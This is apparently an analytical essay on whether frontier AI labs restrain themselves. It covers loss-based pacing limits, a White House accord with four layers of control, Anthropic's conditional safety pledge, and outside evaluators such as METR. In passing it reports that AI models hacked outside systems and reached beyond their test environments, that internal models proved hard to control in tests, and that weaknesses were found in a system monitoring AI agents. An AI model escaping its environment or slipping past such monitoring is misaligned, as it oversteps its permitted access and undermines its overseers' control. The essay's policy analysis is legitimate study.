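When OpenAI published its loss data, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit, in which each lab would promise not to go beyond a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), included the company's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures.

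Kaplan also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve problems, so a lab could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. But publishing the curves gives rivals some of the information they need to check on each other, which labs rarely share.

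### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump has adopted for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

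1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three layers.

The accord contains no penalties, no limit on the speed of development and no minimum budget for safety, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Gan predicts that the accord will not slow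 the race.

Safety incidents clearly influenced the text. The companies agreed that their models should not hack into other systems, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. Warnings from staff may have had less effect. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

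### A promise that became conditional

Anthropic once promised to delay developing or releasing any model that could pose a catastrophic risk. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy to say it would delay such a model only while it believed it had "a significant lead" (Axios, quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*).

Kaplan told Time magazine that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, Futurism reports. His reasoning matches Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team's lead limits how much safety it can maintain. The same reasoning makes the promise weakest in a close race, where the models predict that labs will skimp most on safety.

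Amodei's November essay is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's explanation. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he doesn't mention a lead. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic would stop only when it thought the problem couldn't be solved, and would otherwise keep pace with less careful rivals. An outsider could not tell in advance which situation the company thought it was in.

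### Unreleased models and worried employees

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said these models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

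The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these views are in companies with thousands of employees. However, there is public evidence that the labs have much stronger models than the ones they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had gone unsolved for more than 150 years.

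OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

Delaying pretraining is a more convincing sacrifice than withholding a finished model. A lab that keeps a model to itself loses sales, but it can still use the model to build the next one. It may also have more chips for research, because it doesn't need them to serve customers. A lab that delays pretraining gets its next model later. Anthropic's delay is still hard to weigh because the company did not tell Axios how long it lasted, and because better security also protects the company's trade secrets.

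Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", in Altman's words. The delay might spare it some pressure from shareholders, but Basu notes that it was still reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

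### Letting evaluators in

The clearest voluntary step labs have taken is to let in outside evaluators. Anthropic gave METR its February risk report to review, along with some non-public material. In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, although METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so outside review can improve what a lab publishes.

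The terms of access have changed since then. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of an October review of the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend, but it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR had far more access for the November assessment. It could also disclose when Anthropic removed something important, which is how the public knows that most of the best evidence is missing.

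The evaluators' access revealed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

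The evaluators were also going to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capability and safety research. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have been the best available test of whether the company had moved resources to safety as automation advanced. The only public figure is still the 6 percent for one week in July. When Anthropic published its measurements, it wrote that it would expect the numbers to shift if labs coordinated on a slower pace. This suggests that it would divide its computing power differently if its rivals did too.

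OpenAI also let evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spend three weeks inside the company. They found weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in real use, though METR has not verified this.

Evaluators without legal powers depend on the companies they assess. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. In the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision, arguing that bank regulators are effective only when serious government penalties back them up.

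To enforce a slower pace, evaluators would also need a full record of how a lab uses its chips. Suppose a lab promised not to use a new model for research for 90 days, but auditors could see only 80 percent of its computing. The lab could run the model on the other 20 percent. Lifland therefore argues that nearly every proposal for pacing, including those that don't mention computing, depends on verified disclosure of how labs use their computing.

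### Three explanations

These words and actions could have several causes, each leading to different expectations about how labs will behave. Labs may be willing to hold back only if their rivals do. They may want rules that protect them from new competitors. Or the fear of a disaster that would hurt every lab may be changing what they want.

| Explanation | What labs should do if it is right | What would count against it |
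|---|---|---|
| Labs wait for rivals | Take cheap steps alone, and support expensive ones only if they bind everyone | A lab slows its research while its rivals continue |
| Rules protect incumbents | Support rules that newcomers struggle to meet, and ask for legal protection in return | Large labs back rules that cost them more than newcomers |
| Fear changes incentives | Take expensive steps once the danger becomes clear, even without a rule | Labs keep their full speed as the danger grows |

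The record fits the first explanation best. Anthropic made its promise to hold back conditional on its lead over other labs, and Mowshowitz reads its share filing to mean that it will accept evaluators whether or not other labs do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Admitting evaluators is a small burden, since METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. Over the same months, Anthropic's models continued to improve about twice as fast as before.

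Amodei says a lab can attract employees by adopting a safety practice on its own. New employees often choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. This could help spread cheap measures such as evaluators, but a lab that needs fewer researchers because AI does the work will care less about attracting them. Automation could weaken employees' protests for the same reason.

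One argument for the second explanation is timing. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules for its own benefit. Audits can favour large companies. An audit costing $50 million a year would take half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in annual sales, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

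A company that wanted protection would probably ask for weaker liability and for a federal law that overrode stricter state ones. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei opposes both. The waiting period would also slow the lab with the best automated research the most. Karpf's objection differs from Sacks's because Karpf wants strong regulation and doubts that an industry can restrain itself. A bill that applied only to the largest labs would be a good test, since those labs could not use it to burden small competitors.

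Fear seems to explain when the calls came, but not how the labs then behaved. Amodei's came after progress had sped up over the summer, and the accord followed a run of safety failures. Employees who warn against releasing their company's best models may also risk their jobs and the value of their shares. But if fear were the strongest influence, the labs should already have slowed down, and the only known slowdown is a delay of unknown length at Anthropic.

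A lab can also both fear the danger and wait for its rivals to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is moderate, both firms would prefer a slower pace, but each still races if it expects the other to. Labs in that position would call for a common limit and keep racing until they got one.
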